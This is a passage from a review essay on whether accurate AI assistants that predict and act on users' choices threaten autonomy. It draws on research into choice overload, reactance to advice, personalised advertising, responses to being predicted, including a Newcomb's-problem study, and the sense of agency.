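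It would also be hard to tell whether the assistant had guessed well. Someone with no firm preference may be content with whatever wine arrives, and the company could count this as a correct prediction. So a person's acceptance of a choice is weaker evidence that the assistant guessed correctly in the decisions where having too many options gives people the most reason to want help.

Chernev and colleagues' other conditions for choice overload don't depend on unsettled preferences, so people can be overloaded even when an assistant can accurately predict what they want. A man may know that he wants the cheapest health insurance that covers his doctor and his medicine, yet be unable to compare 40 plans. An assistant with this information could spare him hours of work and a costly mistake. But most of that benefit comes from the comparison, and he would still get it if the assistant recommended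 a plan, explained why and waited for his approval.

There is also some disagreement about who suffers from overload. *Choice overload*, a reference entry on BehavioralEconomics.com, cites work by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that sellers should offer more choice where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks. Feeling ignorant isn't quite the same as having unsettled preferences. A beginner might want a wide selection to learn what exists, so an assistant that narrowed the list for every beginner would sometimes be wrong to do so.

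### Too little choice, and reminders of freedom

According to Zhang and Xu, people can also have too few options. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues published a six-country study of this in 2022. Wikiversity's *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) reports that the study found people's sense of having too little choice predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than their sense of having too much.

If so, an assistant that narrows the options too far may do more harm than one that narrows them too little. But people who dislike every option may well complain that they had too few, when they wanted an option that suited them rather than the chance to choose.

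In *Choose as Much as You Wish*, Fasolo, Misuraca and Reutskaja (2023) tried to make shoppers more satisfied without removing options by using a "freedom cue", a message reminding people that they can choose as much as they like. For four weeks, an Italian basketball shop alternated between weeks with and without 20 posters telling customers to choose any products they wanted. Among the 148 customers who answered a survey at the till, satisfaction averaged 6.87 out of 7 in the weeks with posters and 6.72 in the weeks without.

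That difference is small, and with only four weeks of data, something else, such as a big local game, could have caused it. The weeks without posters had no message, so customers might have responded to any friendly sign. Fasolo and colleagues dealt with both problems in an online experiment with 669 British adults, who chose from 30 face masks at £5 each. Each person was randomly assigned a message about choosing as many masks as they wished or one about choosing as they would in a real shop. The first group was more satisfied (7.76 out of 9 against 7.45) and felt slightly freer (8.32 against 8.10), but didn't buy significantly more masks.

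Unlike most overload researchers, the experimenters asked people directly how free they felt. They estimate that the difference in perceived freedom accounts for about 74% of the difference in satisfaction. That estimate is uncertain because people answered both questions after shopping, and someone in a good mood may give higher marks to everything. But because people were randomly assigned, the experiment does show that a sentence can change how free they feel when their options are identical. An assistant could honestly use such a message to remind the woman that she can still see all 200 dishes, though a company could also use it to make a narrow selection feel freer than it is.

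### When people would rather not be responsible

Narrowing the options doesn't help when there are only two and both are terrible. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died in intensive care after decisions about life support. In France, doctors decided whether to continue treatment, while American parents had to decide themselves after doctors presented the options.

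André and colleagues recount that the French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief than the American parents, who felt more guilt, often doubted their decision, and were angry with the hospital staff for making them choose. Most of the French parents were grateful that the doctors had decided, though some wished they had been more involved. This is better evidence for letting someone else decide than the research on jam, because the American parents seem to have suffered from making the choice itself.

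But a comparison of two health systems cannot show that the right to decide caused the difference. France and the United States also differ in religion, medical bills, how doctors talk to families and what families expect of doctors, so French parents might have felt less guilt even if they had made the decision themselves. American parents might have been furious if a doctor had decided for them, since they would have expected the final word. The interviews also took place after the deaths, when grief may have changed how parents remembered their part in the decision.

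The researchers also ran laboratory studies in which volunteers imagined facing such decisions. Volunteers felt worse when they made the choice than when someone else made it, but they were still reluctant to give it up. Differences between countries can't explain this result, but imagining the death of a child is a poor substitute for living through it. If the result holds for real decisions, asking people beforehand whether they want to choose won't reliably show which arrangement they will find easier to live with.

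The French doctors may have helped parents by taking responsibility, which doesn't require an accurate guess about what the parents would have chosen. An assistant that acts on a prediction of someone's wishes might give much less relief. If a doctor stops a child's treatment on medical grounds, the father can tell himself that the decision was never his. But he may feel almost as guilty as if he had chosen when a program stops the treatment because it correctly predicted he would want that.

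## When does advice make people push back?

People are free to reject a suggestion, but they may still feel pushed by it. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, is the main account of when this happens and how people respond. André and colleagues' warning about anticipation draws on this theory. If better predictions provoke reactance, people should push back harder as an assistant's suggestions improve.

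### From a threatened freedom to a boomerang

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages. It begins with a freedom, which is something people know about and feel able to do. Something then threatens that freedom by making it harder to exercise, or eliminates it. This arouses reactance, and people then try to restore the freedom, most directly by doing what they were told not to do, which psychologists call the boomerang effect. When the United States raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, for example, college students below the new limit drank more. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by encouraging others to exercise it, or they can turn against whoever threatened it.

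Suppose the assistant's message at six o'clock said "You need to order the curry now." The woman knows she could have any of 200 dishes, and she reads the message as pressure to give up the other 199. She gets annoyed, orders a pizza and turns off the messages. Without the message, she might well have ordered the curry.

Reactance tends to be stronger when the threat to people's freedom is severe and when they think someone is trying to persuade them. Brehm also expected it to be stronger when the freedom meets a need that nothing else can meet, or when the threat covers more of a person's options, but Rosenberg and colleagues report little research on either idea. Experts and people in authority seem more threatening than peers. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports that Brehm found more reactance to a restriction aimed at someone personally, such as a boss's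 order, than to an impersonal one, such as a shop running out of a flavour of ice cream. This difference may matter for personal assistants, because their messages are always aimed at their user.

People who can't restore a freedom may eventually give up, so a user who isn't angry may still have lost some freedom. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction begins than after it takes effect. The woman might therefore be angrier about an order she has ten minutes to cancel than about one she can't cancel, even though she has lost less.

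### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did. Since 2005, many have followed James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, who found that treating reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about a message fitted their data best. These researchers ask people how angry a message made them and what they thought of it. The questions measure reactance as a state, a passing response to one event.

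But anger and negative thoughts are different from wanting a freedom back. Schumpe and Leander write that the idea of reactance as a motivation "largely remains a theoretical assumption". Someone can also be angry about a useless suggestion without feeling any less free. Some researchers also ask people whether they felt the message threatened their freedom, which comes closest to measuring the sense of autonomy.

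Other scales treat reactance as a trait, a lasting tendency to see threats to one's freedom. The psychologist Sung-Mook Hong developed the best known of them, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial that used the scale, lists another of its 11 statements: "It irritates me when someone points out things which are obvious to me." A person who strongly agrees with that statement might find a suggestion annoying because it was right.

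Psychologists dispute whether these scales measure reactance at all. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, researchers disagree about how many separate tendencies Hong's statements capture, and one analysis found a single tendency that explained little of the variation in people's answers. High scorers also tend to be angrier and more depressed in general, and critics suspect the scales may measure only emotion. But *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found a large benefit (0.79 standard deviations) from giving highly reactant patients less directive therapy. A scale that measured nothing relevant would be unlikely to predict this benefit.

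### Advice about granola bars and cars

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments that come close to showing whether people push back against advice as such, or only advice that contradicts what they already prefer. All participants were University of Pennsylvania students.

In Experiment 1, 130 students compared four recipes for a granola bar. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, so it beat bar B on both measures, which scored 8 and had 365. Bar A was less tasty than C but had only 125 calories, so it was also a reasonable choice. Each student then read a strong recommendation for or against either B or C. The recommendation came from a health magazine or from a stranger who had taken part in a taste test at a shopping mall.

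The stranger's advice made no significant difference. When the magazine recommended C, 71% of students chose it and were very satisfied with how the decision had gone. When the magazine advised against C, 93% chose it, but they were far less satisfied. Praise for the inferior bar B also backfired, with 87% choosing C. But students were content when the magazine advised against B, which agreed with the figures they had already seen.

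Experiment 2 tested only the magazine's advice about C, with 90 students. Half expected any samples they won to be of the bar they had chosen, and half expected a bar picked at random. Advice against C provoked a backlash only among students who thought their choice counted. This fits Brehm's theory well, because the other students had no freedom for the magazine to threaten. Those who defied the magazine were also unusually confident that they had chosen correctly.

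In Experiment 3, another 119 students filled in Hong's trait scale, and the researchers divided them into more and less reactant halves. Experiment 4 repeated this with 99 students, three small cars and advice from *Car and Driver* magazine. In both experiments, the more reactant students were much more likely to choose the option the magazine had advised against.

| Students | Chose the option after advice for it | Chose it after advice against it | Satisfaction out of 10 (for / against) |
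|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, advice from a stranger | 60% | 59% | 7.1 / 7.8 |
| Experiment 1, advice from a magazine | 71% | 93% | 8.8 / 4.7 |
| Experiment 2, expected the bar they chose | 65% | 95% | 7.4 / 5.5 |
| Experiment 2, expected a random bar | 75% | 44% | 6.8 / 6.9 |
| Experiment 3, more reactant | 53% | 79% | 6.7 / 5.2 |
| Experiment 3, less reactant | 63% | 36% | 7.1 / 6.4 |
| Experiment 4, more reactant | 47% | 92% | 7.0 / 4.9 |
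| Experiment 4, less reactant | 53% | 52% | 6.4 / 6.6 |

In these experiments, students clearly pushed back only when advice contradicted their likely preferences. But every group got a recommendation, so the experiments can't rule out a little reactance to advice that matched those preferences. The more reactant students were slightly less likely than the others to choose the option when the magazine recommended it, as one would expect if even welcome advice irritated them. These differences weren't statistically significant, and when students in Experiment 3 could pick three bars, the more and less reactant halves took almost the same number of C.

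Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred students' preferences from the figures and earlier tests instead of asking each student. Around four in ten of those who heard only from the stranger chose something other than C, so some of the students who read praise for C must have preferred A and found the advice unwelcome. The experiments may therefore understate how much people like advice that actually matches their preference.

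The results on trait reactance are less certain. *Consumer self-construal and trust as determinants of the reactance*, which looked at advice from shopping software, found no important effect of the trait in its second study.

### Would a correct guess provoke reactance?

Over 50 Fridays, the older assistant gives the woman four unwelcome suggestions and the improved version gives her one. If people mainly push back against unwelcome advice, the improved version should provoke less reactance overall, contrary to the accuracy claim.

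A better assistant's mistakes might annoy her more, though. Students pushed back against the magazine but ignored the stranger, and an assistant that is nearly always right would probably come to seem more like the magazine. But she would be worse off only if its one mistake provoked more than four times as much reactance as each of the older version's mistakes.

Schumpe and Leander's explanation of the boomerang effect also suggests that correct guesses are fairly safe. They argue that an action seems to serve one goal better when it harms another, so ice cream looks more enjoyable to someone whose diet it would ruin. Advice against an option can therefore make it more attractive. Suggesting what someone already wants doesn't make the alternatives more attractive in this way.

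Brehm thought people could resist an instruction that matched their wishes. Fitzsimons and Lehmann retell his example of Mr Smith, who usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally potters in his workshop. One Sunday, Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He loses much of his enthusiasm for golf and now most wants to potter in his workshop. Fitzsimons and Lehmann agree that unwanted advice might sometimes have this effect even when it fits a person's preferences, but they didn't test it.

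Mr Smith is an imagined case. He is bothered because his wife has settled the matter, when she could have guessed his plans just as accurately and still asked whether he was playing golf. An assistant that has already bought the curry is more like Mrs Smith than like a magazine that recommends a granola bar, so the example supports the pre-emption claim much better than the accuracy claim.

Advice can also be unwelcome when an assistant has accurately predicted what someone wants. It might know that the woman wants curry but suggest a salad because she has told it she is trying to eat more healthily. She could resent that suggestion even though the assistant has understood both her craving and her plan. Fitzsimons and Lehmann do not establish how people respond when advised to choose what they think they should.

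### When a message knows too much

Marketing researchers have studied a case closer to that of personal assistants, in which companies send messages based on what they know about the recipient. *Getting too personal* (2008), a pair of studies led by Tiffany Barnett White, found that highly personalised emails provoked reactance and made people less willing to click when the company didn't explain how its offer fitted them. The effect appeared mainly among people who saw little use in the service.

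An email can contain many correct facts about someone, such as her home town and her love of cooking, and still try to sell her something she doesn't want, like golf insurance. White told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people "bristle at personalization just for the sake of personalization" and want it to be relevant to them.

In *Improving the effectiveness of personalized recommendations through attributional cues*, Weidig and Kuehnl (2023) varied the accuracy of a recommendation. They asked 343 Europeans to imagine wanting an all-inclusive holiday in Greece and visiting the website of a travel agency they had used before. Some saw packages in Greece, and others saw trips to Dublin and Iceland. Those who saw the Greek packages were more likely to feel that the recommendation reflected something about them, and people who felt this more strongly reported less reactance.

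So accuracy may reduce reactance by making a recommendation feel like the user's own. But that feeling is only correlated with lower reactance, and people may see themselves in a recommendation because they like it. Recommending Greece to someone who has come to book a trip there is also an easy guess.

Weidig and Kuehnl still warn that very accurate recommendations can increase reactance, because people may feel that the company is watching them. *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes three studies of this feeling with 1,800 participants. In some cases, people saw unsolicited ads for headphones or sneakers shortly after talking about the product. Personalised ads nearly doubled the feeling of being watched. That feeling, together with uncertainty about what lay behind the ad, explained 75% of the discomfort people reported.

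An uncanny guess may alert someone to how much a company knows, which is probably the most plausible way for accuracy to cause reactance. But the person may be objecting to the surveillance rather than the guess. A company can watch people closely and still predict them badly, and an assistant can predict the Friday curry from an order history that the woman knows the app keeps. People may also object to surveillance as an invasion of privacy without feeling that their choices are any less their own.

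*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments, which had nearly 12,000 participants according to the JAR Inside the Research Podcast. On average, personalised ads were more persuasive than generic ones because people found them more relevant, and perceived intrusiveness didn't explain the difference. This is some evidence against widespread reactance, although an ad can persuade people while making them feel less free.

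Letting people control the personalisation may also help. In *Reducing reactance to ads by voice assistants* (2025), people who had no option to delete their voice recordings tended to show less reactance if they could customise the ads. The researchers attribute this to the control that customising gave people. In *Psychological reactance to online recommendation services*, expecting a recommendation to be personal made people keener to use a shopping service, while expecting it to threaten their freedom put them off.

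### Commands, hints and correct guesses

Most experiments on reactance test attempts to persuade people, often about their health. Typically, one group reads that they "must" do something and another reads that they might "perhaps" do it. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies with 4,942 participants, supported treating reactance as anger combined with negative thoughts, with anger as the somewhat stronger sign. Both were only weakly related to people's attitudes, with correlations whose absolute values were about 0.20 for anger and 0.16 for negative thoughts.

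*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), by Zixi Li and Jingyuan Shi, is a newer meta-analysis of 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. The correlation between controlling language and reactance was 0.20, which means the average person who read a controlling message showed more reactance than roughly 66% of those who read a milder one. People who felt angrier were less persuaded (r = −0.23), as were people who had more negative thoughts (r = −0.18). So controlling language has a real but fairly small effect, and most people don't simply do the opposite of what they're told.

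*Ditch the directives*, a paper from Hong Kong Baptist University, found stronger reactance when a message concerned a repeated behaviour and when it came as text alone. It suggests that people are more protective of freedoms they use regularly. An assistant may therefore have to take particular care in wording a text-only message about a dinner someone orders every Friday.

In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) studied 955 people and measured reactance in those who had been asked for advice. These advisers felt a greater threat to their freedom when the person didn't ask outright and seemed responsible for the problem, and they then gave worse advice. The experiment supports Brehm's idea that reactance follows from a perceived threat, but it doesn't show how people feel when they receive advice.

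Drinking less usually means giving up something people enjoy, so even a mildly worded message urging it may be unwelcome. These meta-analyses therefore can't show how people respond to forceful wording about something they wanted anyway, as in Mr Smith's case. "Shall I order the usual?" and "You should order the usual" can rest on the same prediction. If the woman resents only the second message, the assistant's accuracy can't be the reason. A correct guess might still trouble her for reasons that have little to do with pressure, such as feeling predictable.

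## Do people choose differently when told they have been predicted?

People may resent the request in a suggestion as much as the guess behind it, but a bare prediction contains no request. Suppose an app tells the woman "You will order the curry tonight" and does nothing else. She could defy the prediction by ordering dumplings, conform to it by ordering curry on a night when she would otherwise have tried something new, or order the curry she wanted anyway and forget the message. Under standard economic assumptions, she would do the last, since the message changes neither the food nor the price.

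Four research teams have tested this fairly directly. Two found defiance, one found possible defiance, and the most recent found many people acting as if they wanted to fit a prediction.

### Why would anyone defy a correct prediction?

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, offer a simple model of defiance. People care about what they get, but they also like to believe that they act freely. They can't observe their own freedom directly, so they judge it partly from what they do. In the model, someone who picks option x gets

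u(x) − αx + v(p)

where u(x) is the benefit of the option, αx is its cost, and v(p) is the pleasure of believing, with probability p, that she acts freely. Without a forecast, p is the same whatever she picks, so she takes the option with the best balance of benefit and cost. If a forecast names exactly that option, p rises as she moves away from it, and her best choice is now a different one.

Suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to be a person who chooses freely or one who chooses out of habit. She also thinks that a person who chooses out of habit would do as the app predicts 95% of the time, and a person who chooses freely only 60%. If she orders the curry, her confidence that she chooses freely should fall from 50% to 39%. If she orders the dumplings, it should rise to 89%. If she values the curry at $20 and the dumplings at $18, she will order the dumplings whenever that extra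 confidence is worth more than $2 to her.

A wrong forecast creates no such conflict, because if the app predicts pizza, she can prove it wrong by ordering the curry she wants. An app that is right on 49 Fridays out of 50 would therefore make her choose between the meal she wants and her self-image more often than one that is right on 46. This is probably the clearest way accuracy itself could do harm, provided the app shows her its prediction.

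In the model, being predictable is evidence against being free. Anyone who defines autonomy as acting on reasons one endorses can reject that, since a woman who orders curry every week because she loves it is both predictable and fully autonomous. But people may still feel that predictability counts against their freedom, and the model only requires that they feel this way.

### Choosing between card designs

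An experiment published in 1975 by T. E. Hannah, E. R. Hannah and B. Wattie found roughly what the model implies. As Gorny and colleagues describe it, participants took a personality test and then repeatedly chose between two card designs. Partway through, they were told that the experimenters had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Those told the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low.

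Only this team, of the four, varied accuracy, and its result is what we would expect if the accuracy claim were true. But the experimenters varied only what they said about accuracy. The predictions were hypothetical, and the experimenters misled participants about them. Participants also got the same payment whatever they chose, so those who defied a prediction ended up, at worst, with a slightly less attractive card.

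Participants may also have treated the announcement as a game. People told that a psychologist can predict their choices with high accuracy may want to prove the psychologist wrong, and they have little reason to try if the predictor is poor. Someone playing that game might go against the predictions without feeling any less free. In their summary, Gorny and colleagues don't say how large the effect was, whether participants saw each prediction before choosing, or, most important for the accuracy claim, whether the high-accuracy group went against the predictions more than the medium-accuracy group.

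### "Predictable" and "consistent"

In 2017 Rom Schrift, Klaus Wertenbroch, Quentin André and Douglas Frank gave a conference talk in Munich called "Threatening free will". André and colleagues, who include three of the four speakers, report that people chose options they liked less when they believed a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences. People kept to their favourites when told instead that a program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences.

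Both programs would need the same information. To judge whether a choice fits someone's preferences, a program has to know which option she likes best, and it can then predict what she will pick. If people minded how much a program knew about them, both descriptions should have bothered them equally, so the difference seems to come from what the words imply.

One possibility is that a prediction makes the choice feel settled because it comes first, while a check on consistency comes afterwards. Another is that people heard "predictable" as a mild insult and "consistent" as closer to a compliment. Someone told he is predictable may order something unusual to show that he isn't boring, without worrying about his free will. People who like to appear consistent might have stuck to their favourites for that reason, even if the program made them uneasy. A group told nothing about a program would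 help to show which word changed people's behaviour, but André and colleagues don't mention one.

Some participants ranked the options instead of choosing one, and their rankings matched their preferences even after they heard that they were predictable. So the message probably didn't change what people liked. Those who had to choose seem to have known which option they preferred and picked another. This resembles the granola bar experiment, in which students defied a magazine only if they expected their choice to count. It's also possible that participants ranked honestly because a false ranking would have felt like lying, while picking their second favourite would not.

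Schrift, Wertenbroch and two colleagues retell the result in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*. They write that people gave up their preferred option to re-establish their sense of autonomy, and that they felt less threatened by the word "consistent". They also suggest a more practical motive, that people want to be able to change their minds and dislike feeling locked into their past choices. A woman who has ordered curry 46 times may not care about free will in general but still want to feel that she could order dumplings.

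Neither account reports the number of participants, the products they chose between, the size of the effect or how the researchers measured the feeling of threat. If people moved from a favourite to something they liked almost as much, the loss was trivial. The contrast between the two words is the most interesting result in this area and worth following up, but without those details it is not an established finding.

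If people do choose differently when told they have been predicted, announcing a prediction makes it less accurate. Suppose an assistant would have correctly predicted a woman's order on 46 of 50 Fridays, but it tells her its guess each time, and this leads her to order something else on six of those 46. Its accuracy would fall from 92% to 80%. André and colleagues point out that describing people's tastes as predictable could make recommendation algorithms less accurate in this way.

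They also raise the opposite possibility, that people may conform to predictions. In earlier experiments that they cite, people showed less self-control after researchers had weakened their belief in free will. If shoppers come to believe that algorithms can foresee what they will buy, they may feel less responsible for buying it and give in to tempting adverts more easily, which would be unwelcome for someone trying to give up takeaways.

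### Predicting how much people will give away

Gorny and colleagues were the only one of the four teams to give people real predictions. They recruited 754 people online from Britain and the United States and gave each 200 points, worth £2, to divide with an anonymous stranger. Participants first answered questions about themselves, such as their age, income and number of siblings. The researchers used these answers to predict whether each person would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200, using a statistical model trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments.

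One group saw their prediction just before deciding, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." Another group read about the program but learned that they would not receive a prediction. In a third group, whether participants saw their prediction depended on a tester who regularly used AI tools and had tried the program beforehand. Two of the three testers chose to pass the predictions on, and one did not.

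In a planned test, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that seeing a prediction pushed people outside the predicted range. People who saw no prediction ended up an average of 2.9 percentage points below their range, and people who saw one straight from the program ended up 4.3 points below, with anyone inside their range counted as zero.

But people who saw a prediction gave 31.5% of their points, against 35.8% in the group without predictions, a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the predicted ranges were so wide. The average gift fell from about 72 points to 63, and a prediction of 51 to 100 points would be correct for either amount.

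This makes the lower giving weak evidence of defiance. Someone determined to prove the program wrong could have given nothing, or more than half. Giving slightly less also left participants with about 9p more. The prediction may also have made giving less seem acceptable, since a person told that she will give between 51 and 100 points might conclude that 51 is respectable. Gorny and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no significant differences between the groups in what people thought others would give or what they considered appropriate.

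People whose tester withheld the prediction gave only about 29%, less than any other group, even though they never saw what the program had predicted. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they saw the refusal as unkind and gave less in return. But if a stranger's refusal to share a prediction can lower gifts by almost seven percentage points, other small irritations probably can too. So the fall of about four points among people who did see a prediction may have little to do with having been predicted.

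The clearest sign of defiance comes from the more reactant half of the participants. Among them, those who saw a prediction straight from the program ended up about 3.6 percentage points further below their range than those who saw none. The less reactant half showed no significant effect. This fits reactance theory, but the analysis was exploratory, and the effect fell just short of significance once the researchers adjusted for everything else they had measured. Participants also filled in the reactance scale after deciding how much to give, so annoyance at the prediction might have raised some people's scores.

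The program wasn't very accurate either. It was right 61.7% of the time when the researchers tested it, compared with 33.3% for a random guess among three ranges. They told participants that it was 85.1% better than guessing, which is true, though some may have taken this to mean it was right 85% of the time. By the researchers' rough figures, about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so a program that always guessed the middle would have been right more often. A correct prediction therefore showed that a participant was like most people, and was little evidence that the program had picked up anything particular to her.

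Gorny and colleagues argue that more accurate and more precise predictions would provoke stronger reactions, but their experiment can't show this because they kept accuracy the same throughout. The claim is plausible, since "You will give 72 points" is more unsettling than a range that covers a quarter of all possible gifts. The experiment also can't measure whether merely knowing that a program can predict them changes how people behave, because every participant knew about the program and any such effect would have been present in both groups.

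### Two boxes and a guaranteed dollar

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A participant sees two boxes. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly predicted the decision already. It put $3 in Box B if it predicted that the participant would take only that box, and left Box B empty if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant doesn't find out what the AI predicted until after choosing.

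| | AI predicted Box B alone | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes Box B alone | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The participant can no longer change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. But if the AI is usually right, people who take one box will usually leave with $3 and people who take both with $1. Philosophers have argued about this for more than half a century.

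In the first of four studies, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, and 26 of 100 did when a random wheel decided what went into the box. In a second study with 601 people, about 44% took only Box B with an AI and 15% with a random generator. The odds of taking only Box B are the number of people who do so divided by the number who don't. With an AI, these odds were about 2 times as high in the first study and about 4.3 times as high in the second. Combining the two studies gives Naito and Shirado's main result, an odds ratio of 3.39, though the share of people who took only Box B rose by a smaller factor.

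About 43% of the people in the AI groups took one box, and each of them gave up exactly a dollar. Naito and Shirado report that this reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. The range is wide because the AI never made any predictions, so the percentage depends on how often the experimenters fill Box B. If they always fill it, people who take one box lose a dollar out of a possible $4, and if they always leave it empty, those people lose a dollar out of a possible $1.

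Making the AI seem more perceptive had no effect. Some participants in the second study first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, followed up with related questions about luck and regret, and finished by claiming to know what they would do next. Of these participants, 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who simply read that an AI had made a prediction.

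Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't seem to explain the choices either. Participants in the AI groups thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and people who took one box gave much the same estimates as people who took both. With these payoffs, even someone who treats her own choice as a clue to the prediction should take one box only if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, she would expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes, so she should take both.

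Naito and Shirado propose that people come to treat the AI's prediction and their own choice as two versions of the same fact about what they will do, which they call predictive binding. A statistical model that allows for this fits the choices slightly better than models that leave it out. But under that model, the probability that an AI strengthens this way of thinking, compared with a random generator, is only 83%, which they acknowledge isn't decisive. People who took one box were also generally more willing to take risks, so some of them may have seen Box B as the exciting gamble and overlooked that taking both boxes includes it.

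In a third study, 303 people imagined similar situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would interview anywhere else. Another company now invites you to an interview. Averaged over three such stories, 27% of people gave up the extra opportunity when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had, so the effect isn't limited to AI. People given a version with a prediction also learned that the company prefers candidates who don't look elsewhere, and some may have turned down the interview out of loyalty or to please the company.

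In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take Box B alone, and the share who did so stayed steady. For the others, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this second group who took only Box B fell from 51.5% to about 31%, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% although its prediction never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prediction. But people in this group who took only Box B always found it empty, when taking both would have earned them a dollar, so they could have learned to take both from the money alone.

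In the last round, 31% of them still took one box, which is harder to explain because they had found Box B empty in all four earlier rounds. The 31% is twice the share who took one box with the random generator, but those people were in a different study and played only once.

### Is taking one box a loss of autonomy?

People can have good reasons to take one box, even though giving up a dollar because an AI has supposedly predicted them can look like submission to a machine. Under causal decision theory, people should choose whatever will bring about the best result, which here means taking both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the option they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, which means taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Both theories have serious defenders. If a woman thinks the AI is right 90% of the time, compares an expected $2.70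 with an expected $1.30 and takes one box, she has acted on reasons she endorses.

In the usual version of the puzzle, where the boxes might hold $1,000 and $1,000,000, evidential reasoning favours taking only one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. Naito and Shirado used a much smaller prize so that they could pay people real money. The smaller prize makes taking one box harder to defend, given their participants' modest faith in the AI. Even so, a participant who misjudges the odds has made a mistake about money, and people often make such mistakes freely.

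The order of events also matters. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) stresses that players need ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because anything they decide before then could influence the prediction. In Naito and Shirado's first study, people read the rules and passed a comprehension test before a cartoon robot appeared to study them. Someone could have decided on one box while reading the rules, hoped the robot would detect this, and then stuck to the decision, which would be more like keeping a promise to oneself than obeying a machine.

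Naito and Shirado don't interpret the pattern as irrational. They speculate that a prediction can make future behaviour feel partly settled, so that people no longer feel fully responsible for it. They report no measure of how free participants felt, but they did ask about free will and determinism, and the answers were unrelated to how many boxes people took. If taking one box reflected a weaker belief in one's own freedom, the two should have been related.

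### Can defiance and conformity both be right?

These experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict one another.

| Experiment | Was accuracy varied? | Could people know the prediction before choosing? | Was the prediction real? | What did defiance cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card designs (1975) | Yes, but only the stated accuracy | Not reported | No | Almost nothing |
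| "Predictable" or "consistent" (2017) | No | Yes, by guessing that it was their favourite | Not reported | A less-preferred option |
| Dividing £2 (2024) | No | Yes, it appeared on the screen | Yes | Nothing, if they gave less |
| Two boxes (2026) | No | No | No | It depended on the prediction, which they couldn't see |

A person can't deliberately defy a prediction without knowing what it is. In the boxes task, people couldn't tell whether the AI expected them to take one box or two. They behaved like the kind of person they hoped the AI thought they were, which isn't quite the same as conforming to its prediction. Naito and Shirado's repeated game did reveal the predictions, but only after each round, and the people who moved towards the prediction were also moving towards a higher payoff.

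The predictions also had different consequences. Nothing happened to the people choosing card designs if the experimenters had predicted them correctly, so they gave up very little by protecting their self-image. In the boxes task, participants received $3 if the AI had expected them to take one box. Gorny and colleagues' model is consistent with both results if people weigh their pleasure in feeling free against what they could gain from being predictable. People do this outside the laboratory too. A poker player hides her habits from her opponents, but a borrower with a perfect repayment record is glad when the bank's software predicts that he will repay.

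To test this explanation, researchers could show everyone a prediction of their choice, then pay some people for matching it, pay others for going against it, and pay the rest the same either way. If people match the prediction when they are paid to, and defy it only when doing so doesn't lower their pay, one motive is enough to explain the results of all four teams.

In all four sets of experiments people made the decision themselves, so pre-emption can't explain why their choices changed. The card designs and the "predictable" wording are therefore the best support for the accuracy claim so far, even though one relies on deceiving people about accuracy and the other on a difference between two words. But people can choose differently without feeling less free. A woman who orders dumplings to spite the app may feel freer, even though she misses the dinner she wanted.

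## Does an action still feel like one's own when a machine completes it?

In the experiments on prediction, people made each choice and carried it out themselves. An assistant that fills in an order form or finishes a sentence does part of the work, even when it only does what the person has decided. This could weaken the person's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the result. Researchers have looked for this effect in people using cursors, aircraft simulators, robots and writing tools.

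### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure whether an action feels like one's own is to ask people to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." But people may work out what they must have done instead of reporting what they felt, or give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Many researchers therefore use a less direct measure, intentional binding, which the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues described in 2002. People tend to judge a deliberate action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were.

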